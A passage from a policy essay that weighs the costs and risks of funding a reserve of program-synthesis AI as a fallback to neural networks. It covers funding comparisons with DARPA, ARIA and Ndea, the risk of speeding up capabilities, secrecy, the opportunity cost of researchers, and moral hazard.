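### What existing projects pay for

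Several organizations already spend more than $12 million on related work, but none of them set out to maintain a fallback.

| Project | Money | Role of neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ndea | Reportedly $43 million raised | Part of its original design; it now says it wants to replace deep learning |
| DARPA's ANSR | $46.6 million over four budget years | Half of a hybrid |
| DARPA's CLARA | Up to $2 million per team | Permitted, along with other kinds of machine learning |
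| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million from 2024 to 2027 | AI agents write the code and proofs |
| ARC Prize 2026 | $2 million in prizes | Permitted, and used by most known winners |

Ndea comes closest, if it gives up neural networks, but Y Combinator still describes the company's first goal as merging deep learning with program synthesis. The $43 million figure comes from an unofficial company profile. That much would pay 15 people $300,000 a year each for more than nine years, though computing would use up some of it. But Ndea aims to build AGI, so it has little reason to keep a modest system ready for hospitals.

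DARPA started ANSR, short for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, to combine neural networks with symbolic systems. Its reasons were that machine learning is opaque and needs too much data and computation, while symbolic systems can be verified but cope badly with real-world uncertainty (DARPA 2022). According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), ANSR's budget grew from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million in 2026, probably because the project was nearly finished. One participant, the research institute SRI, received $5.4 million, according to its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*.

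CLARA may contribute more to a reserve than its purpose suggests. DARPA (2026) planned to start it on June 22, 2026. CLARA requires logical reasoning to be part of how a system learns, rather than a separate tool that a neural network calls. Teams can use language models, but can also choose logic programs and simpler statistical methods. They may have to learn the logic programs from data, a form of program synthesis, and DARPA expects them to publish their software.

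ARIA, by contrast, canceled an £18 million award for a specialized machine-learning team and put the money into tools for AI agents. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that leading AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. If a crisis made the agents unavailable, the finished software would keep running and people could still check it, but they would have to write new proofs themselves with tools designed for machines.

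Forecast International reports that in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Each contract could be worth four times ANSR's whole budget, and Anthropic's $895 billion in future commitments is about 19,000 times that budget. A reserve could never compete with spending on that scale, but a single foundation could afford to fund one.

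The lack of continuous funding is a bigger problem than the amount. ANSR is winding down, Safeguarded AI ends in 2027, and CLARA's awards last two years. Unless another grant follows, the people these projects train will take other jobs.

### If the work succeeds too well

Research on a fallback could speed up dangerous AI. A program-based system might become powerful itself, or its methods might make neural networks more capable. Some of the people doing the work want these advances. Ndea is trying to build AGI, and ARC Prize lists accelerating the discovery of AGI among the contest's goals. Case and Danger sketch ways for language models to turn themselves into hybrids.

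MIRI explained in 2018 why the effect is hard to predict. Some discoveries are like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for every result, making calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Others are like probability theory, which can't recognize a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. A method for checking program libraries would probably resemble interval arithmetic, but a much better way to search for programs could be more like probability theory.

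Even safety tools can make AI more capable. David Dalrymple, then director of Safeguarded AI, told ARIA that AI companies could use the program's open-source tools to train models in formal reasoning. A proof checker suits this purpose because a model can't easily fool it. Dalrymple considers such training a benefit because better models would make the tools more useful.

Governments can limit neural networks partly by controlling the chips needed to train them. If a general program-based system ever needed as little computing power as AlexNot, those controls would do little to stop people from building it.

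However, a small reserve is unlikely to add much to what AI companies can already do. They have models that write programs and search with them, and Tufa Labs' experience suggests that hand-built aids may lose their value as models improve. But the potential harm is so large that even a small chance of it matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $30 billion of harm would cost an average of $30 million a year, more than the reserve's estimated benefit after costs.

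### Secrecy, narrow topics and limits on scale

A funder could reduce this risk by keeping results secret. MIRI did this and found that its researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about where an idea might lead. But MIRI also expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and show donors what they were paying for. Secrecy would be an even bigger problem for a reserve, because after a trigger many organizations would have to adopt the fallback quickly, with engineers who had never seen the code.

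Strict security can also exclude the people a reserve needs. The nonprofit that ARIA planned would have had to prevent leaks of "concrete algorithmic ideas" as well as model weights. Universities could help set up a separate organization, but ARIA barred them from hosting the work directly. The same rule would make it harder for a reserve to train students. One compromise is to publish the narrow tools and withhold only major improvements to general search, with copies held by several trusted institutions.

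Limiting the research to narrow topics costs less. Researchers could work on billing, simple controllers and ways to make programs readable, and leave out general library learning. Such work can be valuable even if no trigger occurs. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA project, HACMS, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The drawback is that narrow work would bring a general program-based AI no closer, though a funder who mainly wants a substitute for narrow jobs in a crisis would lose little.

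Limits on scale are harder to reconcile with readiness. A funder could make a sudden leap in ability less likely by requiring every experiment to fit on a few office computers. But then people would not find out whether library learning can handle large problems until after a trigger, when being wrong would matter most. An occasional larger trial under outside supervision would partly answer that question. The limit would also protect less as methods became more efficient, since a good enough search might do something dangerous on a few computers.

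### Researchers who could be making neural networks safer

People who can build program synthesizers could also help make neural networks safe. They could verify the code that AI agents write, or replace parts of a network with readable programs, as Hayes and colleagues did. If neural networks remain dominant, this work is more likely to matter than a fallback is.

The cost depends on what the researchers would otherwise do. The $12 million reserve would employ about 45 people. If a quarter of them would otherwise have worked on the safety of neural networks, each producing $1 million a year in benefits beyond their salary, the reserve would cost society another $11 million a year. That is nearly all of the $14 million that remains at the low end of the estimated benefit. If most of them would otherwise have joined companies to make AI more capable, hiring them might improve safety.

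The objection is stronger if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027. Safety research would then be especially valuable now, and a doctoral student who starts this year would finish too late to help. A funder who shares their view should leave the university groups out of the reserve and keep the cheaper parts.

A reserve could also call up people from other jobs, as armies do with reservists, instead of employing them full time. Thirty engineers who normally verify software or study neural networks could join a three-week exercise each year, which would take less than two person-years of work. They would get less practice at program search than full-time specialists, and the exercises would show how much this slowed them down.

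### False comfort

People who believe that a fallback is ready may take more risks with neural networks. Economists call this moral hazard, and the usual example is a driver who becomes careless after buying insurance. A company might release a model it has doubts about sooner, or a government might put off a safety law, because it assumes everyone could switch to the fallback.

Let r be the share of a crisis's damage that the fallback would prevent on average, and let k be the proportional rise in the chance of a crisis because people feel safer. The reserve reduces the expected damage only if

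(1 + k)(1 − r) < 1, or k < r / (1 − r)

A weak fallback can do more harm than good if people's trust in it makes a crisis even slightly more likely. Suppose the fallback has a 20% chance of working and would then prevent a tenth of the damage, so r is 2%. The reserve would do more harm than good if it made a crisis just over 2% more likely, for example from 5% a year to a little over 5.1%.

A $12 million project probably wouldn't have even that much influence. Companies release models quickly because of competition and the money at stake, and few of the people who make those decisions would have heard of the reserve. The danger would be greater if a company or government promoted the reserve as a reason not to worry.

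A fallback could also make people more cautious, because switching off a dangerous network is easier when something can replace it. ARIA originally hoped for a similar effect. It wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only under mathematical safety guarantees, by showing that AI could be useful under them. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely, and the project had turned to other ways of protecting society. It did so before finishing its demonstrations, so the idea remains largely untested.

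Publishing the results of every readiness exercise, including the failures, would be the best protection against overconfidence in the reserve. If a government read that six engineers had needed three months to replace one insurance form, it would be unlikely to think it could stop using neural networks within a week.
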